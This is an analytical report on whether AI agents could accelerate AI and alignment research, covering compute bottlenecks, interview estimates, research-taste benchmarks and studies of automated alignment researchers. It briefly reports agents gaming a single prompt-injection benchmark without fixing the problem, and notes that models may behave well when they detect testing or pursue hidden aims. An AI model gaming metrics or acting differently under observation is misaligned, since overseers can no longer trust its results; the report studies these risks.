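Faster coding speeds up small experiments more than large ones that take much longer to run than to code. As a hypothetical example, suppose a small experiment takes eight hours to code and one hour to run. Coding 30 times as fast cuts the total from nine hours to about 76 minutes, making the experiment about seven times as fast. If a large experiment takes 40 hours to code and two weeks to run, the same change makes it only about 11% faster.

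The interviewees gave these estimates for the whole scenario:

| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years of progress in 2; 10 years in 4–5; 30 years in 10 |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 5 years in 18 months |
| 3 | 8–11 times, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3–4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1–2 |

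Forethought summarises the overall pace as 2 to 20 times faster, although Researcher 1 estimated only 1.5 times for the first three years. All of these figures are guesses, and the interviewees stressed how uncertain they were.

They also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected progress to be ten times as fast at first but only about three times as fast over a longer period. This would happen if the copies quickly used up the improvements that need little compute. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow. One interviewee gave a possible reason for growth, saying that a discovery as important as the transformer would probably come within 3–10 years and that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work around it.

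### Getting more out of the same processors

Forethought then asked how 900 times the labour might get around the shortage of compute. The table shows the speedup each researcher expected from four changes. The figures for the first three changes apply to the experimental part of a project, and those for the last mostly apply to the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of staff and processors |
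|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | Less than removing bugs | More than removing bugs | About the same as removing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | Massive | Not much |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

The interviewees evidently did not calculate their estimates of the overall pace of AI progress from their other figures in the table. Researcher 5's other figures multiply to about 1.5 at most, yet Researcher 5 expected AI progress to go 3 to 10 times as fast, so most of that gain must come from somewhere else. Researcher 3's multiply to at least 400, but Researcher 3 gave 20 for the overall pace.

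Interviewees disagreed partly about what counts as a bug. Ordinary coding errors waste little time in large runs, because researchers usually try the code at a small scale first. Errors are more common in some kinds of work, such as reinforcement learning. A researcher can also write correct code for a misguided question and discover the mistake only from the results. One interviewee thought avoiding such mistakes in every experiment would be a significant gain.

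Interviewees also disagreed about how much the copies could improve on people's choice of experiments. Choosing well, a skill known as research taste, can save compute as well as time. One interviewee thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few far more valuable than the rest, and that the copies might find more of those few. The copies could also read the entire research literature, which no person can.

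Forethought also lists constant monitoring and early stopping among the possible gains. If a team runs 100 experiments of ten days each, and 60 are clearly failing after two days, stopping those 60 cuts the total running time from 1,000 days to 520. The reduction is smaller if some good methods start slowly, because the team has to let doubtful runs continue.

Interviewees disagreed most about how much the allocation of compute matters. Researcher 4 thought it mattered little, and one interviewee pointed out that companies already work hard to keep their processors busy, especially for large experiments. Another expected large gains from running the organisation better, since executives can be slow to pass on information and some teams do work of doubtful value. But this person also suspected that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that happen anyway.

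### Methods that work only at large scale

Researchers routinely run smaller experiments to save compute. In 2024, the main constraint was the time needed to write the code. Agents have since taken over most of that work at the leading companies, so a researcher can now test many more ideas at small scale.

A small test can give the wrong answer. One interviewee's example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on the smaller models could have abandoned one of the field's most useful methods. The interviewee suggested choosing the smallest scale that still gives useful information, but researchers do not always know that scale in advance.

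Some work doesn't need large experiments. One interviewee thought abundant labour could produce better prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The same person said that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training for a particular purpose, used little compute and was limited more by talent. Another interviewee said they would use most of the copies to write training data. Groups of copies would work on scientific problems, and the company would train its next model to imitate their combined output.

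More thinking would help less where the data has to come from the physical world. Robotics is short of such data, and an AI system that controls a fusion reactor has to be tested on a real one. One interviewee would therefore use the extra labour to build laboratories that return results faster.

The supply of compute might also grow. Interviewees expected a company with so much labour to use it to earn money, buy more processors and design better chips.

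### A simple model of labour and compute

A formula makes it easier to compare the estimates. Suppose that, with compute unchanged, the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to a power x. If 900 times the labour doubles the pace, then:

900^x = 2, so x = ln 2 / ln 900 ≈ 0.10

If the pace rises 20-fold, x is about 0.44. Doubling the labour speeds up progress by about 7% at the low end and about 36% at the high end. Even the most optimistic of the five therefore expected strongly diminishing returns.

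The calculation treats 30 copies as equal to one person thinking 30 times as fast, which is probably wrong. Two people can duplicate each other's work, and one interviewee said that adding engineers can slow a project. If 30 copies achieve only as much as four people would, the company has 120 times as much useful labour instead of 900 times, and x is between about 0.14 and 0.63.

In this model, returns to labour diminish but never reach zero. Another 900-fold increase in labour would again multiply the pace by 2 to 20. Anyone who thinks compute is a hard limit will reject this conclusion, because researchers would eventually have nothing to do but wait for results.

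### A ceiling on the speedup

Economists describe such a limit with a constant-elasticity model. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* contrasts this approach with a power-law model in the style of the economist Charles Jones. If L and C are labour and compute as multiples of today's amounts, and the two start out equally important, then:

pace = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches 0, the formula turns into a power law. When ρ is negative the inputs are complements, like drivers and lorries, and adding more of one eventually stops helping without more of the other. If compute stays fixed, the pace can then never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's, or about 5.7 times for ρ = −0.4.

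With that value, 900 times the labour makes progress about 4.8 times as fast, well inside Forethought's range. A second 900-fold increase raises this only to 5.6. A power law that also gives 4.8 after the first increase would give 23 after the second. We cannot tell from the interviews which model is right, because the interviewees estimated the effect of only one increase in labour.

The difference matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress would accelerate without additional chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's objection that if labour and compute are complements, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, but noted that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy.

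One argument against a low ceiling is historical. Research compute grew roughly ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while the research workforce grew far less. If the two inputs were strong complements, compute should have become nearly worthless for lack of people to use it, but companies kept buying more.

Defenders of the ceiling reply that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Suppose such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of a frontier training run. A company with enough research compute for two frontier runs can then do 200 of these experiments. If its research compute and the size of a frontier run both grow tenfold, it can still do only 200. The number of useful experiments may therefore have hardly changed since 2012, despite the enormous growth in compute.

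Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted constant-elasticity models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute looked like good substitutes when they used research compute, but like strong complements when they adjusted for the size of frontier models. Four companies provide too little data to determine which measure is right.

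Critics of the second version point out that researchers still use transformers and other methods developed on models that are tiny by current standards, so small experiments must have lasting value. A company could also choose fast progress with smaller models over slow progress with the largest. Defenders can answer that some methods, such as training models to reason at length, would probably have shown no benefit on a model as weak as GPT-2. Forethought's interviewee gave a similar example.

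Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that algorithmic improvements have let researchers reach the same result with less compute, so each advance can allow more experiments on the same processors. The report still predicts that the limits on experiments and the months needed to train each new model will slow progress, but argues that there are plausible ways around both.

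### The slow corporation

Another argument against a low ceiling asks people to imagine having less labour instead of more. It compares three companies with the same total processor time, about 10 million years on Nvidia's H100 chip:

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
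| Quality of staff | Median of a frontier company | Similar to a frontier company's | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The different amounts of time represent different speeds of thought. AI systems that do research and think 50 times as fast as people would do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, and their chips would be 50 times slower relative to their thinking.

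Most people expect the slow company to achieve much less than the ordinary one, even with the same total compute. Proponents of the argument guess that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's progress. The step from the ordinary company to the automated one is at least as large as the step from the slow company to the ordinary one, so they infer a speedup of at least 10 times, with a best guess of about 20. Anyone who expects the automated company to gain little has to explain why reducing labour would slow progress much more than adding labour would speed it up.

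One possible explanation is that the slow company does badly only because nobody has designed AI research for its conditions. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and could not finish an ordinary large training run in a week. If the field had always worked under those conditions, it would have developed training runs that finish in a day and programs that search for good designs automatically. The slow company would then do better, and the argument would imply a smaller gain from automation.

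Adding research labour might also happen to stop helping much near today's level, because researchers may already be choosing nearly the best experiments they can, so more thought would add little. Proponents reply that this would be a strange coincidence, because researchers whose brains worked 50 times more slowly could make the same claim about their own level, and we would know they were wrong.

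Another objection is that a thousand research groups working in parallel may produce the same 20 insights 50 times over, and somebody has to combine their results. One critic who raised this still accepted most of the argument but lowered the guess from 20 to 10.

The thought experiment makes a ceiling of two or three times harder to believe, because such a ceiling would mean today's companies are already very close to the limit. But it relies on intuitions about companies nobody has seen, so its figures of 10 and 20 deserve no more confidence than the interviewees' estimates.

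### What company researchers said in 2025 and 2026

In 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, 11 participants named compute as a limit. Some of them considered it an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Five participants named data as a limit. One researcher at a frontier company said that human time was still "a very key constraint on progress" in 2025, but expected this constraint to disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough.

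Participants in ten of the interviews said that competition for processors between research and customers gives companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves. A former company researcher suggested that agents running on $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. At that rate agents would be much cheaper than researchers, but the comparison leaves out what a company short of compute for experiments could have learned by running experiments on the same processors.

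METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the limits at one company. METR had access to internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic progress over the next 12 months, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

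METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Even if METR is right, its finding is compatible with what the Forethought interviewees said, because they were describing a 900-fold increase in labour, and a company can avoid a shortage of experiment compute for a year by buying more or moving it from other uses.

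Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute probably accounts for much of the speedup. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but training compute is not the same as research compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them K times as much compute to test their ideas. If it does, progress rises K-fold, and AI labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli takes METR to attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, and counting only the labour portion reduces that share to 44%.

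The argument depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives. Buying more processors costs money, and taking them from customers reduces revenue, so the company may have added less than the model implies. The exponent is also higher than most of the Forethought estimates imply. With that exponent and fixed compute, 900 times the labour would speed up progress by a factor of about 42, twice the highest of the five estimates.

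In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Yet Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research that month.

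Both can be true because better algorithms come from experiments. A company may need a great deal of compute to discover a method that then lets it do the final training run with little. Smaller final runs would also reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments, and critics who doubt the ceiling is low expect companies to get around it this way.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar statement the same day. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs grow little, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish, too, still considers compute an important foundation for research.

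Kaplan and McCandlish spoke for a company that was taking part in a debate about regulation, and neither of them said in these statements how much of its compute goes to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. If several companies regularly published their compute allocation, outsiders could see whether experiment compute grows along with AI labour, as Tadepalli assumes.

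### Why the wider field gave a different answer

CSET's respondents were more inclined to hire people than to buy compute. Much of the difference from Forethought's results arises because CSET asked about adding to the resources people already had, whereas Forethought assumed almost unlimited labour.

In the constant-elasticity model, with ρ = −0.4 and labour and compute equally important at the start, a 1% increase in either speeds up progress by about 0.5%. After a 900-fold increase in labour, another 1% of labour speeds it up by only 0.06%, while 1% more compute speeds it up by 0.94%. The same researcher could therefore reasonably ask for another colleague today but for more processors in Forethought's scenario.

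CSET's respondents could often choose topics to suit their equipment. A researcher who wants to improve a frontier model has less freedom, because a method has to work at the model size the company plans to use.

The samples also differ. Forethought's interviewees best represent people who expect fast progress, and those people have more reason than most to think about what would happen once labour was no longer scarce.

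## Ideas and research taste

When experiments have to wait for processors, it matters a great deal which ones researchers choose to run. Many researchers say that ideas limit their work, but they can mean three different things by this:

- They have too few ideas.
- They have plenty of ideas but can't tell which ones are good.
- They have a vague concern and can't turn it into a question that an experiment or a proof could answer.

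Alignment researchers complained of all three in the 2022 survey, and each needs a different remedy. A language model that produces fifty suggestions a minute helps a researcher with too few ideas, but makes the problem worse for one who can't choose between ideas.

### Having ideas and judging them

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 15 of whom distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out. These 15 included both optimists and sceptics, and they often thought having ideas was harder to automate. Many said that AI lacked creativity. A forecasting researcher split AI R&D into selecting experiments and implementing them, and linked selection to research taste.

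Creativity and selection are separate abilities. Two participants thought AI systems could easily generate many ideas, and that the hard part was validating them and discarding the bad ones. The figure of 15 includes both participants who expected AI to run short of ideas and those who expected it to choose badly, so it doesn't show how many held each view.

One doctoral student said that judging ideas might be especially hard to learn because research ideas have a "long tail": most are mediocre, and a small minority have a very large impact. The student added that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise that minority in advance, and that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data rather than what is exceptional.

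Suppose, for illustration, that 10 ideas in 1,000 are excellent. A model that calls every idea mediocre would be right 99% of the time but would never find an excellent one. A much better judge might recognise nine of the ten excellent ideas and reject 90% of the rest. It would still approve 99 mediocre ideas, so only one in twelve of the ideas it approved would be excellent. Examples to learn from are also scarce, because it can take years to find out that an idea was excellent.

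### Long backlogs and early choices

Researchers with a backlog have good reason to say that a lack of ideas doesn't limit them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has many more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Time spent on well-specified problems is therefore taken from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. The AI safety employers who wanted iterators more than connectors were in a similar position, as was the Forethought interviewee whose experiments were already waiting for processors.

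Anthropic argues that AI would keep speeding up research even if Claude never developed good research taste, because people who choose the direction and delegate the rest can steer far more work than before.

On the other side, Owen found that planning is quick but vital, since good engineering can't rescue a project that was not worth doing. *rTaste* (2026), a test of how AI agents choose experiments, similarly argues that an agent that proposes experiments with predictable outcomes uses a limited budget poorly, even if it runs every one correctly.

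Both cases can hold for the same team if projects differ greatly in value. Suppose a team has a list of 100 possible projects and time for ten. Ninety are worth 1 point each, nine are worth 10 points, and one is worth 100. The table shows how many points the team can expect, depending on how it chooses:

| Situation | Choosing at random | Choosing perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 projects from a list of 100 | 28 | 190 |
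| Twice the staff: 20 projects from 100 | 56 | 200 |
| Twice the ideas: 10 projects from 200 | 28 | 280 |

A team that chooses projects at random is right to report a shortage of staff, since doubling its staff would double its results. But learning to choose well would multiply its results by almost seven without adding staff. More ideas of the same quality would not help this team, though they would help a team that chooses perfectly, which would gain little from more staff. If every project were worth the average of 2.8 points, choosing well would make no difference and results would depend only on staff.

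A team that could carry out all 100 projects would collect all 280 points without any skill at choosing among them, provided it recognised the valuable results afterwards. AI agents make this feasible when experiments need little compute, but not when each one takes weeks of scarce compute.

### Trial and error on problems with a score

Two experiments at Anthropic show how far trial and error can replace good judgement when ideas are easy to test. In one, Wen and colleagues' April 2026 study of weak models supervising stronger ones, AI agents far outperformed two researchers. The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so relying on the researchers' taste would have ruled out some useful results.

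The nine agents made much more progress when each received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to different training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the performance gap as the researchers had.

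More detailed guidance made the agents do much worse in less formal trials, where Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before they began. The pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed in practice, and the agents wasted compute by continuing to pursue them after the first bad results.

A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested agents against more researchers. It covered ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about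 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five safety benchmarks by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

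For comparison, 28 researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way.

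The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

This comparison favours the agents. They tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each result, whereas the researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it after seeing it run. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct contest, and they add that researchers at frontier companies might have developed stronger ideas. The study does support the narrower conclusion that many attempts with feedback can beat eight hours of thought without it. Running an agent also cost only about $4 an hour, while each researcher earned $150.

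The winning ideas for deception show the advantage of feedback. The best human idea and the best AI method both involved training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. They differed mainly in refinements, and a researcher who can't run the method has little way of knowing which refinements work.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction would improve the agents' search. They started each of 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The search was more varied at first, but that advantage disappeared within about 20 methods.

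This seems to conflict with the April study, in which different starting points helped a lot. The August agents used a newer model, began with a literature survey, and received complete proposals instead of vague hints. Any of these differences could explain the results.

The unguided agents also had human ideas to work from, since every team read the same kind of literature survey before it started. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. In a single run without the survey, agents closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% with it.

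The agents wrote up 1,601 methods across the ten failures, but often kept returning to one type. Chen and colleagues tried to counter this by rejecting any proposal that an AI judge did not rate as surprising enough. The new winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. But in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy, so novelty is a poor substitute for judging quality.

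Above all, people had already described each failure and chosen tests for it, and the choice of tests mattered a lot. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it reads, and gave the team a single benchmark to improve. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the model worse on another, so the agents had found a way to raise the score without solving the underlying problem.

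Anthropic also cautions that even the full set of evaluations only approximates real-world behaviour, and that the study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

### When people can learn from results too

A later test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), let participants revise their ideas, which the researchers in the August study could not do. *TasteVal* recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of eight AI research tasks, which included selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Both the experts and the AI models described an experiment, had a separate coding agent run it, and used the results to plan the next one. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of processor time on one H100 chip.

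This design separates taste from coding skill because everyone used the same coding agent. Jaffe and Sherburn measured taste by how much compute it took to reach a given score. If the best expert needs 20 hours of processor time and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about one-thirtieth of an expert's average cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring how much compute they used, have doubled only about every 15 months.

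By this definition, better taste can make up for a shortage of experiment compute, since doubling taste gives the same result in half the processor time. AI already does better than the experts on this measure, but Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and made them easy to verify, with quick feedback. The experts also could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, though they might do so at work.

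### Judging proposals without a score

Many questions in AI safety have no objective score, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models against expert opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety experiments in answer to 45 questions, which were mostly based on real proposals for a research fellowship. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5, and four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

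Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. When a researcher felt strongly confident about a revised judgement, people outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. They estimate that experts agree with the preferred answer on these pairs 77% of the time.

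Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of cases, the highest rate of any model. The other models did so in 41% to 59% of cases, which is not clearly different from chance with so few pairs.

The benchmark includes only pairs about which an expert felt sure after talking to a colleague, so the gap between the experts' 77% and the models' 60% may overstate how much better experts are at judging proposals. On the full set of first impressions, experts barely agreed with each other, so models had little shared judgement to match. People who rely on one experienced colleague's quick opinion of a proposal may learn little more than that colleague's preferences.

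The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of the 129 cases, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal. Researchers can avoid misunderstandings by reading carefully, but they may need to run an experiment to settle a disagreement about what it will find.

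The models made some errors because, when two proposals answered the same question, they often preferred the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, but there were only 18 pairs. Fable 5's accuracy also rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. The gap may therefore come partly from how people use the models.

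A high score on TASTE would show agreement with ten researchers, who could all be wrong. *rTaste* notes that opinions of a research idea can change once someone carries it out, and Wen and colleagues saw agents succeed in directions the researchers had dismissed. TasteVal instead used experimental results to determine who was right, and the best model beat the experts. That model was also newer than any in TASTE and could learn from each experiment before choosing the next. The two tests differ in too many ways to show whether AI is worse at judging work that has no score, or whether expert opinion is a poor standard.

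In a small blind trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the fellowship, against proposals from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. One ranked 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. People had chosen the two from 40 that the AI generated, so even the better result depended on human selection.

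Other groups are looking for larger sources of judgement to learn from. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports training small models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards to predict which idea in each pair would score higher. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,099 machine-learning proposals with peer reviewers' ratings of how sound they were.

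Leaderboards avoid the problem of conflicting opinions, but they show only which method did better on an existing test. The doctoral student in the Field interviews worried about ideas that start a new line of work, which may not have a leaderboard yet.

### Turning concerns into questions

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), language models were clearly better at finding a general research direction than a specific plan. The study gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared their proposals with what those communities published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches, and they reached only 18% of the human level at matching ideas. This figure probably understates how many of their ideas were good, because an excellent proposal that no researcher pursued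 would count as a miss.

Africa considers this kind of step the main bottleneck in alignment research. Deceptive alignment, for example, is the concern that a model might only appear to share its developers' aims. To study it, researchers have to define it precisely enough to write a test, and have good reason to believe the test measures the right thing. In three of the five research agendas Africa discusses, the researchers explicitly state that they have not found the right precise questions.

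Africa expects brainstorming with AI to make this work perhaps twice as productive. But choosing among definitions lacks most of the features that make a task easy to automate, such as results that are easy to check, a clear specification and fast feedback. Africa's evidence comes mainly from conversations and the team's own agendas. Africa calls the quantitative evidence "thin" and asks readers to suggest benchmarks that test this ability.

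The most serious reply is that running many experiments could make taste less important. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might compensate for poor taste, as it would for a team that could do every project on its list. Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste or just diversity, if only the results count. In their problem, a method that sounds elegant may do worse than a simple one.

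Having agents try everything answers worries about taste better than it answers Africa's point about precise questions. Agents can do this only if there is a reliable way to score their attempts, and creating one means deciding what the vague concern amounts to. Wen and colleagues accept much of this, since they expect the key bottleneck in alignment to move from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

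Anthropic hopes that progress on well-defined problems will eventually help with vague ones. If agents found much better ways for a weak supervisor to train a strong model, researchers could use those methods to train agents on tasks that are hard to score, such as planning a research project. This is still only a possibility because the agents' best method has not carried over cleanly to production models.

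AI may also learn the missing skill. Anthropic compares research taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned to do. The rapid improvement on TasteVal fits this prediction, though only for problems that someone else has already defined. Africa also considers this possible and suspects that what feels like intuition to a researcher might be quite searchable. New ways to check claims about alignment could also make formalisation much easier to automate, but Africa forecasts no such change in the 18 months to September 2027.

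## Checking results and reviewing AI work

When AI agents can try 150 methods in two days, someone has to judge 150 results. Suppose an agent reports that a training method cuts sycophancy on a benchmark from 30% of answers to 20%. The improvement may come from a bug in the scoring code or a lucky run. The score may also have improved because the model now disagrees with everyone, including users who are right. Or the benchmark may ask only single questions, while the researchers care about sycophancy that starts when a user keeps pushing for an hour. Researchers settle these doubts in the evaluation stage, which takes up a larger share of the work as AI makes results easier to produce.

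### Alignment often lacks an agreed score

Researchers who want more capable models can often agree on how to measure progress, such as by checking whether a new design reaches the same accuracy with less compute. Alignment researchers want to know how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested, but a model may behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested.

Even when a score exists, a careful team has to check more than the score. After its agents found ways to reduce ten alignment failures in August 2026, Anthropic tested the best methods on a benchmark held back from the search, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements carried over.

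Safety methods also have side effects. MATS reports that people who build these methods into products at frontier AI companies must reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. They therefore have to measure each change in several ways, and someone has to decide how much loss on one measure is acceptable for a gain on another.

The blog post *Alignment is not solved* accepts that automated alignment research may get stuck on "fuzzy" tasks, such as applying research taste, that nobody knows how to evaluate reliably. It proposes getting around this by letting the models try lots of things, keeping the interesting findings, and having the models replicate those many times.

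A hypothetical example shows why replication helps. Suppose agents try 400 methods, of which 20 work. The test detects 80% of the methods that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. It passes 16 good methods and 19 bad ones, so more than half of the apparent successes are false. If the agents repeat the test on those 35, about 13 good methods and one bad one pass again.

Replication works only if the errors are independent. It can show whether a result was luck, but if the benchmark measures the wrong thing, or all the agents misread the question in the same way, the repeats will agree and still be wrong.

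Evaluation problems also slow down capabilities research and other sciences. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith writes that this gives companies that want to automate valuable work a strong reason to solve them. Carlsmith finds this only somewhat reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm and because broad automation of science might arrive only after AI has begun to speed up its own development. That would leave less time for alignment research and raise the risk of scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims.

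### What the interviewees said about checking

Owen rated analysis among the hardest tasks to automate, partly because it has to be highly reliable. Misreading one experiment can misdirect the next.

Four of Owen's participants raised reliability, and all of them warned that checking an AI's work could cancel out the time it saved. Two, including P8, also thought that researchers might have to study the details of an implementation to understand its result, even if the implementation was correct.

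AI can speed up that study, though. In August 2025, engineers and researchers at Anthropic used Claude most often to fix code errors and learn about the company's code. A researcher who didn't write a program can ask AI how it works, although in 2024 P2 considered AI's explanations of code weaker than a human engineer's.

Forethought's interviewees described a broader kind of bug, an experiment on a misguided question. Reading the code would not reveal this, because the code does what its author wanted. The interviewees also said that removing ordinary coding errors would not speed up the analysis of experiments, although they expected abundant AI labour to help with analysis directly.

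A company researcher told Field and colleagues that, until recently, models had been unable to rank their own answers. The researcher expected human time to stop limiting progress once models could judge those answers themselves. A professor in the same study said that a striking milestone would be 10,000 lines of generated code that were all correct. A reviewer who expects even one bad line may have to read all 10,000 to find it.

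### When review cancels the gain

If a task takes 10 hours by hand and 1 hour with AI, AI makes it ten times faster before review is counted. With 4 hours of review, the task takes 5 hours, so it is only twice as fast. With 9 hours of review, AI saves no time.

Now add a chance q that the review turns up a serious fault and the researcher has to redo the task by hand:

expected time = 1 + r + 10q

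| Review time | No faults | Fault in 1 task out of 5 | Fault in half of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 4 hours | 5 hours | 7 hours | 10 hours |
| 7 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours | 13 hours |

The gain now disappears at r = 9 − 10q. If one task in five needs redoing, review can take at most 7 hours. If the AI redoes the task until it passes, the expected time is (1 + r)/(1 − q), which reaches 10 hours at the same value of r.

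Short reviews look best only because this assumes that review catches every fault. Suppose one task in five has a fault, a 4-hour review catches all faults, and a 1-hour review catches half. The 4-hour review gives an expected total of 7 hours. The 1-hour review gives 3 hours, plus a 10% chance that a fault goes unnoticed. If a missed fault later wastes 40 hours, the two reviews have the same expected total. If it wastes more than 70, the 1-hour review is worse than doing the task by hand, assuming that people working by hand make no such mistakes. A team that spends a month building on a false result loses far more than 70 hours.

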